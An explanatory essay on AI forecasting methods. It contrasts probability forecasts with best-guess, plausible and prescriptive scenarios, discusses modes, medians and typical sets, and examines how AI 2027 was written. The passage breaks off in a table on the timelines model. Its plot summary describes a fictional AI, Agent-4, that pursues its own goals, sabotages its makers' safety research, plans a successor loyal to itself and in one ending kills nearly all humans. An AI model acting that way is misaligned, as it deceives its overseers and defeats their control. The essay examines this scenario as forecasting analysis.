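# Plausible Scenarios and Most-Likely Forecasts in Writing about the Future of AI

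## What a forecast claims and what a scenario claims

Some writers on the near future of artificial intelligence attach probabilities to events. Others write stories, dated by month or year, in which companies, governments and AI systems act and react. Some of these stories describe what the writer expects, some describe a possibility the writer wants readers to take seriously, and a few describe what the writer would like governments to do. Readers and journalists tend to use "forecast", "prediction" and "scenario" interchangeably for all of these. But each kind of writing can be wrong in a different way, so a reader who mistakes one for another will judge it by the wrong standard.

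### One question answered three ways

Take the question of what AI will do to American jobs over the next few years.

A *probability forecast* states the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. On Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts on future events, traders in 2026 gave a 60% chance that US unemployment would pass 8% at some point before 2030, and a 47% chance that it would pass 9%, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*. These forecasts cover unemployment from any cause, so a rise caused by a war or a banking crisis would count as much as one caused by AI. To forecast the effects of AI in particular, forecasters have to include it in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) did this by describing different levels of AI progress and asking economists which would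 best match the world in 2030. The economists gave 47% to a "moderate" level, where AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days, and 14% to a "rapid" one, where AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even for the rapid case, they forecast unemployment of only 6%. That seems at odds with the Kalshi prices, and the disagreement is easy to see because both groups gave numbers.

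Another way to answer is with a *scenario*, a connected account of how events could unfold, usually in chronological order. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a *best-guess scenario*, trying at each step to describe what seemed most likely. In the passage on late 2026, AI has started to take jobs and create new ones. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well. The stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington.

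Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is also a scenario, and a much darker one. It is written as an investment memo from a day in June 2028 when US unemployment is reported at 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". This makes it a *plausible scenario*, which claims that its events are possible and consistent with one another but leaves open whether other outcomes are more likely.

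### What would count as an error

If US unemployment stays below 8% until 2030, that would not refute the Kalshi traders' forecast, since a 60% chance of passing 8% leaves a 40% chance of staying below it. A single outcome is still some evidence about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose a rival had put the chance of passing 8% at 10%. If unemployment does pass 8%, the traders gave that result six times the probability the rival did. If it doesn't, the rival gave that result a little over twice the probability the traders did, 90% against 40%. Neither result settles who is the better forecaster. Settling that takes many forecasts and a check of their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 60% chance, about sixty of them happen.

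Readers can find some errors in a probability forecast before the outcome is known. For example, unemployment cannot pass 9% without passing 8%, so a forecaster who considers passing 9% more likely than passing 8% has made a mistake. A forecaster can also define an event so loosely that people will not be able to agree afterwards whether it happened.

A best-guess scenario is wrong when the things its author expected fail to happen. The AI Futures Project accepts this standard, giving "predictive accuracy" as its goal and hoping that people can judge years later who was right. But stories seldom include margins of error. If the stock market rises 15% in the year instead of 30%, it is unclear whether that counts as a miss. Few readers would fault the writers if the Washington protest never took place, or drew 3,000 people, but more would if AI had left the job market for junior programmers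 untouched. A fair judge therefore first needs to know which parts of the story the writers meant as predictions.

Unemployment of 4% in June 2028 would not refute the Citrini memo, because Citrini never claimed that the 10.2% in its scenario would happen. A critic has to challenge the reasoning that connects the events. In the memo, AI improves and companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. Companies with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their margins, and the loop repeats with "no natural brake". One obvious objection is that falling sales would slow the loop by making companies cut their AI budgets too. Citrini Research anticipates this with the example of a firm that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall. If most firms could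 not or would not do this, that step in the scenario fails, whatever unemployment turns out to be.

The memo did draw roughly this kind of attack. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight that drew on current economic data, as Fortune (2026) reported. Present-day data can count against a story about 2028 only if they bear on whether its mechanism works. Good headline numbers in 2026 would not count against the memo, since it describes record profits and a booming stock market until October of that year. A plausible scenario is therefore hard to refute early, but writers who disclaim prediction also cannot claim much credit as forecasters if unemployment does reach 10%.

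A plausible scenario can also fail by contradicting itself or by being useless. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wrote a group of AI scenarios for policymakers, started from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. These give 512 combinations, and the team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it dropped an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would probably not treat AI as such an urgent security matter without the rapid gains that research brings. It also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team didn't consider these futures unlikely, but it thought the misuse cases were more relevant to policy. The published scenarios are therefore not a list of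 the most likely futures.

### The most likely year and the median year

Even a writer who means to predict has to choose what to predict, and this choice matters a good deal for dates. The invented numbers below show one forecaster's beliefs about when some AI milestone will arrive.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
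| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031 | 10% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The *mode* is the most likely value, here 2027. The *median* is the value with half the probability on each side. The running total is 45% at the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. If the 15% for that year is spread evenly, the total reaches 50% around the end of April.

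Both numbers describe the same beliefs. The forecaster can truthfully say "2027 is the most likely year" and also "there is a 75% chance that it won't happen in 2027". They differ because the milestone cannot arrive before the present but can be late by any amount, which makes the probabilities lopsided. An average would not help, because it cannot include the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

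Another problem with the mode is that it depends on how we group the years. If we put everything after 2029 into a single category, "2030 or later, or never", that category becomes the mode with 40%, well ahead of 2027, while the median stays the same.

Suppose the forecaster publishes a story set in 2027 and a year later, having changed no number in the table, mentions a median of 2029. A newspaper that compares the two dates will report a two-year delay that never occurred. Something similar has happened. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old modal year with a new result calculated from median values. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had in fact moved his forecast later, but subtracting a mode from a median does not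 show by how much. His median for AI that matches top human experts went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

The new result was not strictly a median either. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the median date from the date its computer model gives when every input is set to its own median. The two can differ noticeably, because combining the uncertainty in all the inputs can shift the median.

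### Core claims and filled-in details

A story has to specify more than dates, including its characters' jobs, its companies' names and the size of any protest. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was asked what readers should take from the story. He said the team tried to describe what it thought most likely on the most important points, such as the timing, the misalignment of the AIs (their having goals that their makers did not intend) and the involvement of government. But then, he said, "we had to fill in a bunch of details" that the team considered unlikely.

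A *core claim* is a part of a scenario that its author means as a prediction or on which the outcome depends. A *filled-in detail* is a specific that the story needs but that its author does not particularly expect. The second condition for a core claim covers plausible scenarios, which may contain no predictions. Citrini's loop of layoffs and AI spending is a core claim because the crisis would not happen without it. The memo also describes a product manager earning $180,000 a year who loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. She is a filled-in detail because the crisis would happen without her, and the memo itself says that she matters less than the combined effect of several hundred thousand people like her.

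The line between a scenario's core claims and its filled-in details is not always clear, as one of Lifland's own examples shows. His team had to give the AIs in the story a particular set of goals, and it chose one that, as he recalled, it considered perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Yet the catastrophe in one of the story's endings depends on the AIs having goals that conflict with human ones. That the goals conflict is a core claim, while their exact content is closer to a filled-in detail. A critic who disputes the exact content may not refute the general claim, but a defender should not fall back on the general claim every time a specific one fails. The distinction matters all the more because a story with many parts is never more likely than its least likely part. Writers could prevent many of these disputes by marking which statements are core claims and which are details, but they rarely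 do so thoroughly.

### Three questions and four views

Researchers who study the future have long disagreed about what the word "scenario" should cover. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. These types are usually called predictive, explorative and normative. Börjeson and colleagues note that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have called a prediction a scenario. They include the predictive type because many practitioners use the word that way.

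The narrower usage persists. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) describe scenario writing as a method that aims at plausibility and explicitly does not try to predict. They asked news readers, technology developers and content producers to write short stories about AI and the news five years ahead, each with a setting, characters and a plot. The best stories, judged on whether they were creative, specific, believable and plausible but not on accuracy, earned a bonus. The forecasting textbook that contains OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* similarly contrasts forecasts based on scenarios, each of which may have a low probability, with other methods based on expert judgement, which aim at a likely outcome.

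Recent writing about AI includes all three types. *AI 2027* is mainly about what will happen, and the Citrini memo is mainly about what could. *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, is about how a goal could be reached. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one plausible enough to aim for. This makes it a *prescriptive scenario*, a text that shows people carrying out a recommended course of action. The same group wrote *AI 2027* in much the same format, which is a good reason to check a text's stated purpose before judging its contents.

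These choices correspond to four views about how best to write about the future of AI. On the best-guess view, an author should commit to the most likely course of events in enough detail that others can say where they disagree. Those who prefer plausible futures think a possibility can be worth preparing for before anyone agrees on how likely it is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners already work this way. Forecasters who favour separate probabilities would drop the story and give a probability for each question, so that they can measure their accuracy. Writers who recommend a plan use a scenario to work through it step by step, so that readers can see what it would require and where it might fail.

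## What "most likely" can mean for a whole story

For a single date, the mode and the median are easy to find once the probabilities are written down. A story is harder because it has dozens of parts. An author who wants to write the most likely story could choose the one path with the highest probability, a path that resembles what usually happens, or one in the middle of the range. These can be very different stories. Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team never worked out in much detail which target it was aiming at.

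### Twenty likely details make an unlikely story

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. If a story has twenty details, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. With fifty such details it is about 0.5%. Each of the fifty details would have to be 98.6% likely for the whole story to have an even chance of being right, and few interesting statements about AI two years from now are that likely.

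The words "given the earlier ones" make a large difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that spies steal a company's AI model and a 30% chance overall that the company locks down its offices. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of both. But a theft is a good reason for a lockdown. If the chance of a lockdown given a theft is 90%, the chance of both is 18%. A critic who multiplies the separate chances of a story's events will usually make a coherent story look less likely than it is.

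Kokotajlo built this kind of dependence into his method for *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 essay describing the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. Each year only had to make sense given the years before it. He still expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account. In a later interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims.

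The arithmetic is not in dispute, but it makes every other story with as much detail improbable too. Kokotajlo compared his essay with other such stories, saying he knew of no similarly detailed account that was clearly more plausible. A story can also be almost entirely right despite a few errors. If each of twenty details independently has a 90% chance of being true, the author should expect about eighteen to be right, and there is a 96% chance that at least sixteen are. Someone deciding whether to trust the story's general picture should care more about those figures than about the 12% chance that all twenty details are right.

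### The likeliest path is an unusual one

Writing down the most likely event at every step does not necessarily produce the best available story. Lifland called this approach "a bit degenerate" and gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a story written this way would never include anything extraordinary.

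If the months are independent of one another, the probabilities work out as follows.

| Extraordinary events | Over 24 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 16% |
| One | 36% | 30% |
| Two | 13% | 27% |
| Three or more | 3% | 27% |

Over five years, the expected number of extraordinary events is 1.8, and the chance of having none is only 16%. The path with no events is still the most likely single path, about 32 times as likely as a path with one event in, say, month 17 and none in any other month. But there are sixty paths with exactly one event and 1,770 with exactly two, and their combined probability is much higher than that of the uneventful path.

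The independence assumption can fail because one extraordinary event can cause another. A war, for example, could lead to a trade embargo and then to a financial crisis. If events cluster in this way but still average 1.8, a period with none becomes more likely. An author who expects clusters has somewhat more reason to write a calm story, but should also think that a story with one shock probably needs several.

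An uneventful story misses the outcomes that information theory calls the *typical set*. This is, roughly, the collection of sequences whose probability is close to what a random draw usually gives, and for long sequences it contains nearly all the probability. The single likeliest sequence often lies outside it. *Typical Sets*, an online statistics lesson, uses the example of a hundred trials that each have an 80% chance of success. The likeliest sequence is a hundred successes in a row, which has a chance of about 2 in 10 billion. Any particular sequence with exactly eighty successes is about a trillion times less likely, but there are so many such sequences that the chance of getting exactly eighty successes is about 10%.

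David MacKay's textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003) has an example that is closer to the problem of writing a story. MacKay took strings of a hundred digits, in which each digit has a 10% chance of being a 1 and is otherwise a 0, and compared fifteen random samples with the most likely string, which is all zeros. The samples contain between seven and sixteen 1s. The all-zero string has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. If each 1 stands for a surprise, the all-zero string is the story an author gets by choosing the most likely event at every step, and the samples look like what actually happens. One sample is nearly 400 million times as likely as another, but nobody would call it a better picture of the process. The probability of an exact long sequence is a poor guide to whether that sequence is representative.

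The step-by-step method can even miss the most likely path. For example, a government might either leave AI companies alone (60%) or take them over (40%). If it leaves them alone, three equally likely outcomes could follow. If it takes them over, one particular outcome follows 90% of the time. An author going step by step starts with the 60% option and reaches a story with a 20% chance, while the main story that starts with a takeover has a 36% chance. Looking only one step ahead favours likely first steps, even when what follows them is very uncertain.

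### What counts as one outcome

Grouping affects the contents of a story as much as its dates. Suppose five companies could be leading in AI in 2028. One has a 40% chance and its four rivals have 15% each. The favourite is the most likely leader when each company is counted separately, but if the rivals are grouped as "some other firm", that outcome is more likely, at 60%. An author who names the favourite has picked the most likely company but will probably be wrong.

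The favourite can also lose first place if it is divided more finely. If its 40% is split according to whether its lead is short, medium or long, each version might have 13% or 14%, less than any of the undivided rivals. That comparison is unfair because the rivals were not split, but stories often do something similar without anyone noticing, by describing some possibilities in detail and grouping others together.

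*AI 2027* partly avoids the problem by inventing its leading company, OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project says it did this to avoid singling out a real firm. The choice also makes the claim much less likely to be wrong, because OpenBrain can stand for whichever American company is ahead. The scenario is still specific about the size of the lead, with the other companies three to nine months behind. A close race between several companies would be a different scenario.

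In Lifland's example, too, the most likely outcome depends on how the possible paths are grouped, even though their probabilities stay the same. Of all the individual paths through the next five years, the most likely is the one without extraordinary events. But the paths with at least one such event have a combined probability of 84%, compared with 16% for the path with none. Lifland made this point briefly himself when he said that the answer depends on the level of abstraction.

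Someone who calls a story the most likely one should therefore list the alternatives they compared it with. They may mean that it is more likely than any other story this detailed, which is a fairly weak claim. If they mean that things will probably go this way, the claim is much stronger, and it can only be true of a broad group of stories.

### Why a smooth story runs fast

On balance, surprises slow things down more than they speed them up, because each step, like the final milestone, can be late by far more than it can be early. This imbalance makes leaving surprises out more harmful.

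Suppose a story has ten stages. Each has an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of hitting an obstacle and taking twelve. A story that follows the most likely outcome at every stage has no obstacles and takes 30 months, but the chance that all ten stages avoid obstacles is about 11%. The median number of obstacles is two, which brings the total to 48 months. Adding lucky breaks shortens the total only a little. If each stage also had a 20% chance of taking just one month, with the chance of three months cut to 60%, the average total would still be 44 months.

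In the version without lucky breaks, 48 months is also the most likely total, with a probability of 30%. The date on the most likely path can therefore be 18 months away from the most likely date, so a smooth story does not necessarily show the most likely date. The *AI 2027* team's claim that 2027 was the modal year has to rest on a forecast of dates, because repeatedly writing a plausible next step could not have established it.

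Building projects often finish late even though no particular mishap is likely enough to put in the schedule. AI development could be delayed in the same way by a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, a strict new law, or a financial crash that dries up investment. Adding any one of these to a story makes that exact story less likely, but probably makes its date more accurate.

*AI 2027* includes dramatic events, such as China's theft of OpenBrain's model, but these follow from the main plot, and few outside shocks interrupt it. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, found the scenario "very… ordinary" compared with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo replied that this was mostly because Thane had learned more about AI since 2021, but he agreed that *AI 2027* was more "toned down". It had several authors, more scrutiny and limited space, and the team deleted many subplots.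 A committee that cuts whatever any member finds far-fetched will produce a story with fewer surprises than real events have. Lifland said that the team probably "should have sampled more crazy things happening".

The early part of the scenario can reasonably be defended because the AI Futures Project based its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Disruptions also occurred in the years that produced those trends, so extending them already allows for an average amount of disruption, even if the text mentions none. This defence weakens from 2027, when AI speeds up AI research in the story and progress no longer follows past trends. The group called its account of that year, in which AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything, roughly its median guess. It added that progress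 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, which means the same year of progress could finish less than ten months earlier or as much as four years later.

When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander, who rewrote its prose, said in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been "annoying". Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly in about four futures out of five. That label is clear and useful, but readers of the scenario's own website would not have seen it there.

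### What a median future could be

Alexander's percentile works because it sorts futures by speed alone. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had a bolder title on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. A median requires an order. Dates, prices and unemployment rates have one, but there is no natural order that puts a future with an arms race and weak unions before or after one with a treaty and a stock market crash.

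Stories can be ranked by a single quantity, such as the date when AI overtakes human experts. A median story is then any story in which that date falls at the median, whatever else happens in the plot. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same events and dates until they split, after which humanity dies in one and survives in the other. Ranking them by the date of a milestone before the split would put both in the same place.

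Another option is to set every quantity in the story to its own median, but that combination may never occur. Suppose only three futures are possible and all are equally likely.

| | AI progress | Government control | Public opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | slow | moderate | strong |
| Future B | moderate | strong | weak |
| Future C | fast | weak | moderate |

The median is "moderate" in every column, but no future has all three moderate, so a story made of medians would be impossible. Such a story would also have no extraordinary events in any month, just like the story made of the most likely steps. This is because, if we count an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the median is 0 for any event with a chance below 50%.

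Kokotajlo's essay does not fit the label even when we sort by date. He later commented that his median for advanced AI was around 2029 when he wrote it. Yet as he worked forward year by year, the plot reached a point where an AI takeover seemed imminent, and his unfinished draft for 2027 included one. We would expect this if writing step by step makes stories run fast, but one case cannot show that the method was the cause, and Kokotajlo attributed the result to the trends he was extending. He published only the part up to 2026, and he suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had found that part about right without noticing where it was heading.

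The charitable reading is that "median future" was shorthand for "neither my optimistic nor my pessimistic guess". Kokotajlo's group was more careful in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where it defines the modal year and the median arrival date for one milestone at a time. That seems right, because a story can include a median date for a milestone, but it is hard to see how a whole story could be a median.

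### Coarser claims, branches and dice

Authors who want a detailed story that is not misleading have a few options, and each fixes a different part of the problem.

Writers can make coarser claims. "The stock market rises strongly" is safer than "the stock market rises 30%", and "something delays the leading company by at least six months" is safer than naming the cause. Raising the probability of each of twenty details from 90% to 97% lifts the chance that all are true from 12% to 54%. Of these remedies, only this one makes the whole story more likely to be true, but it also makes the story harder to continue. A war over Taiwan and a new safety law might both cause a six-month delay, but the war would leave companies short of chips, while the law would leave them with plenty of chips and more inspectors. Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought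 it valuable to offer specific hypotheses even when each is unlikely.

Branches keep the detail and show more than one outcome. *AI 2027* splits when a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down after signs that the AI is working against its makers. Lifland said the team worried that a single ending would make it look more certain than it was. The team also learned from writing the hopeful ending, because it tried a version in which a long slowdown succeeded and could not make the geopolitics believable. But ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 endings, so an author has to pick a few. The AI Futures Project picked its second ending because it wanted a more hopeful one. Readers may assume that the two endings are equally likely, though the team thought the bad one more likely. Because the branch comes late, both endings also share the same pace of events before the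 vote, so a delay left out of 2026 is missing from both.

The remaining option is to add surprises at random, at their expected rate. For each month of the story, the author rolls dice with a 3% chance of an extraordinary event. If one occurs, the author rolls again to choose it from a list weighted by likelihood, then works out the consequences before moving on. Over five years this gives about two surprises on average, so the story has a realistic amount of turmoil and, if the list includes enough delays, a realistic pace. The method requires a decent estimate of the rate, and it can't produce an event that isn't on the list.

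It also exposes the author to ridicule. If the 3% is spread evenly over thirty kinds of event, each has a 0.1% chance of happening in a given month, and a story that includes one in a named month will look absurd to anyone who takes it as a prediction. Lifland expected critics to make this objection. One solution is to publish several draws side by side, so that readers can see what changes and what stays the same. Of ten five-year stories, one or two would have no extraordinary events. But *AI 2027* took its team more than a year, and Lifland said that even moving the existing plot to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work.

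An easier compromise for an author with room for only one story is to decide on the median date for the main milestone before writing. If the draft reaches the milestone two years early, the author can add obstacles to delay it to that date. The author's core claim is then that there will be obstacles, and the particular war or lawsuit is a filled-in detail.

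## The scenario as the author's best guess

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a story about the future of AI should be an attempt to predict it. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025) that most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, and he considers it dangerous to learn from because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly. He had already complained in *What 2026 looks like* that authors usually know how a story will end and arrange the events to get there, whereas real events run from past to future. He suggests starting in the present, repeatedly asking what would really happen next, and accepting whatever ending results.

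### From a workshop to a sequel

The 2021 essay came out of an online workshop that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace ran that June for AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. The announcement, Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021), asked people to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, revise, and repeat. One of its sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants needed no literary skill and could just criticise if they preferred.

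Kokotajlo told Sun that some participants, like him, wrote a dated timeline of events starting in the present, while many others treated the task as a fiction exercise and wrote about, say, a character's day in 2035 with her AI husband. The organisers' stated purposes allowed both. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists aims such as checking that abstract views about AI, especially about extinction or safety, have plausible concrete versions, and noticing themes that recur across stories. A story can serve those aims without being anyone's best guess, so the stricter goal of prediction was largely Kokotajlo's own.

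Daniel Kokotajlo drafted *What 2026 looks like* in a couple of hours and then, by his rough estimate, worked on it half-time for two months. He found it hard, and wrote that at several points he put down something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on. A scenario offered as a "best guess" can therefore include events that seem implausible to its author.

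Kokotajlo meant the essay to continue past 2026, but OpenAI hired him the year after it came out, which limited what he could publish. He wrote another scenario there that has never been released. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, and the essay's reputation for accuracy helped the sequel find an audience.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security.

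The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to an ending. It then scrapped the whole draft and started again. Rewriting makes sense for this method, because an author writing about 2027 may realize that companies or governments should already have been doing something in 2026, and would have to go back to add it.

When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, it paused for *tabletop exercises*, games in which people play governments, companies or AIs to see how events might unfold. It ran about 25 over the whole project. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team considered turning the events of one game directly into the plot. Instead, it wrote its own story and borrowed ideas from the games. That was probably wise, since a single game depends heavily on who is playing. But players make moves that a lone author wouldn't think of, or would reject as too odd.

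The team also sent drafts out for several rounds of comments. In the largest, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people responded, including AI researchers, think-tank staff and congressional aides. But when the team asked people in Washington how politics would develop, Kokotajlo said, nobody knew. An early draft had SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, becoming law, but the governor later vetoed it. Commenters can also more easily catch a bad step in a story than show that a quite different story would have been more likely.

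Alongside the story, the team wrote five supporting forecasts, which affected the plot to different degrees. Lifland told Filan that the team did much of the work on computing power early and put the results straight into the scenario. For the AIs' goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the one it considered most likely. The "takeoff" forecast, about how quickly AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, helped set the time between milestones. The timelines forecast, about when AI would automate coding, had less influence on the plot and later drew the heaviest criticism.

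Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. The AI Futures Project credits him with "the fun parts of the story" and itself with the boring ones. By Kokotajlo's account, the team chose the events as its best guess and Alexander changed how they were told. Kokotajlo's claim to be predicting depends on this division of labour, because a writer who is free to change events for drama is writing ordinary fiction.

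### The plot and its two endings

In 2025, companies release AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 the leading American company, OpenBrain, is using its AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster, and later that year China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps the race close. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. But Agent-4 has its own goals and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while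 China is two months behind. If the committee votes to keep racing, Agent-4 builds the successor it wants, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, robots transform industry, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, its next AIs are on humanity's side, and people survive, though a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

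Only the racing ending follows Kokotajlo's rule about writing forwards, since the team wrote it without aiming for any particular result. For the slowdown ending, the team went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely happen if humans were to remain in control. That is still a kind of prediction, but the team fixed the outcome before making it. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions separate it from failure.

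Readers can easily miss this difference because the website presents the endings as two buttons at the same fork. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about extinction from AI, calls the racing ending the only realistic path presented and the slowdown "an exercise in hope" full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The team would accept part of this criticism. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should, since OpenBrain gains only a few months and can't be confident that its fixes have worked. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee is right to slow down, but it doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either ending.

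### What the method is good for

Kokotajlo's main argument for writing such stories is that the author learns from doing it. He told Collier that someone may expect a certain outcome, then try to write the steps that lead to it and find plot holes they can't fix. Or they may have dismissed a possibility as crazy and discover that each step towards it makes sense. The team had the first experience when it tried and failed to write a believable long slowdown. That is some evidence that a long slowdown would be difficult, though five people working to a deadline could also have missed a way to do it.

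Writing year by year can also raise questions that nobody has asked. Kokotajlo's favourite example from 2021 is a passage on what he called "chatbot class consciousness", after the Marxist term for workers' awareness of their shared position. He had written that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to chatbots, so he had to consider what would happen when they asked the chatbots about their feelings. Inconsistent answers would embarrass the companies, so the companies would train the chatbots to follow a party line. But users would find a bland denial boring. In the story, the chatbots end up saying consistently that some things are painful to them and that the system is unjust. He told Sun that he wouldn't have thought about any of this if he hadn't gone through the years one at a time.

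In one tabletop exercise for *AI 2027*, players asked their very capable AIs to build reliable lie detectors for humans. The American and Chinese governments could then make a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted, because each could question the other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking it. The president also began testing officials for loyalty, found that many were only pretending to be loyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until that game.

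His unpublished OpenAI scenario gave him the less exotic idea that once one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a selfish reason to demand safety rules, because rules would slow the leader down. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies likewise call for immediate regulation in July 2027, but they are too late.

These benefits are real, but it isn't clear that they depend on trying to predict. A merely plausible story could have led someone to the lie detectors just as well. Trying to predict does add a rule for choosing the next event. An author who is trying to be right has to ask what the two governments would do, rather than letting the treaty hold or collapse as the drama requires. That makes it harder to slip in a convenient step, at least if the author is honest.

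A best guess also gives other people something definite to disagree with. Kokotajlo told Collier that people often talk past one another when they argue in abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff", when each could say which story they expect. MIRI, for example, went through *AI 2027* section by section and partly drifted into alternative scenarios. The AI Futures Project offered thousands of dollars in prizes for full rival scenarios, but Kokotajlo told Sun that about 15 people entered, mostly with work of very low quality. This is not too surprising, since he estimated that *AI 2027* took five people working full-time for more than half a year. The poor response matters because he was counting on other people's scenarios to form a tree of possible futures, which would correct the false impression of certainty that a single story gives.

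Publishing a best guess also makes its author accountable. Kokotajlo thinks that dozens of people could have written the 2021 essay as accurately as he did, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. If such people wrote down what they expected, their knowledge would spread faster, and everyone could later see who had only seemed to understand. In the essay, he challenged anyone who would hold its errors against him to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test of who writes the best detailed stories, but it is less fair to a critic who thinks that nobody can predict in such detail and that forecasters should claim less.

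Kokotajlo sees scenarios as a complement to such modest claims, not a replacement. He told Collier that conventional forecasting, with its separate questions and probabilities, is great and that he encourages everybody to do it. *AI 2027* tries to offer both, with a panel of figures that changes as the reader scrolls and a set of supporting forecasts. When it came out, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that it improved on earlier scenarios in its detail and its "ability to show receipts".

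### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of one of those supporting documents, the timelines forecast. The forecast estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

One of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project noted that this horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months since. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, decided how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and projected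 when AI would reach it.

Much of the argument is about the shape of the projection. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to 45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The table compares this curve with one on which every doubling takes 4.5 months. Both curves leave out the extra speed from AI helping with AI research, which the model adds separately.

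| Time horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | 10 | 45 | 29 |
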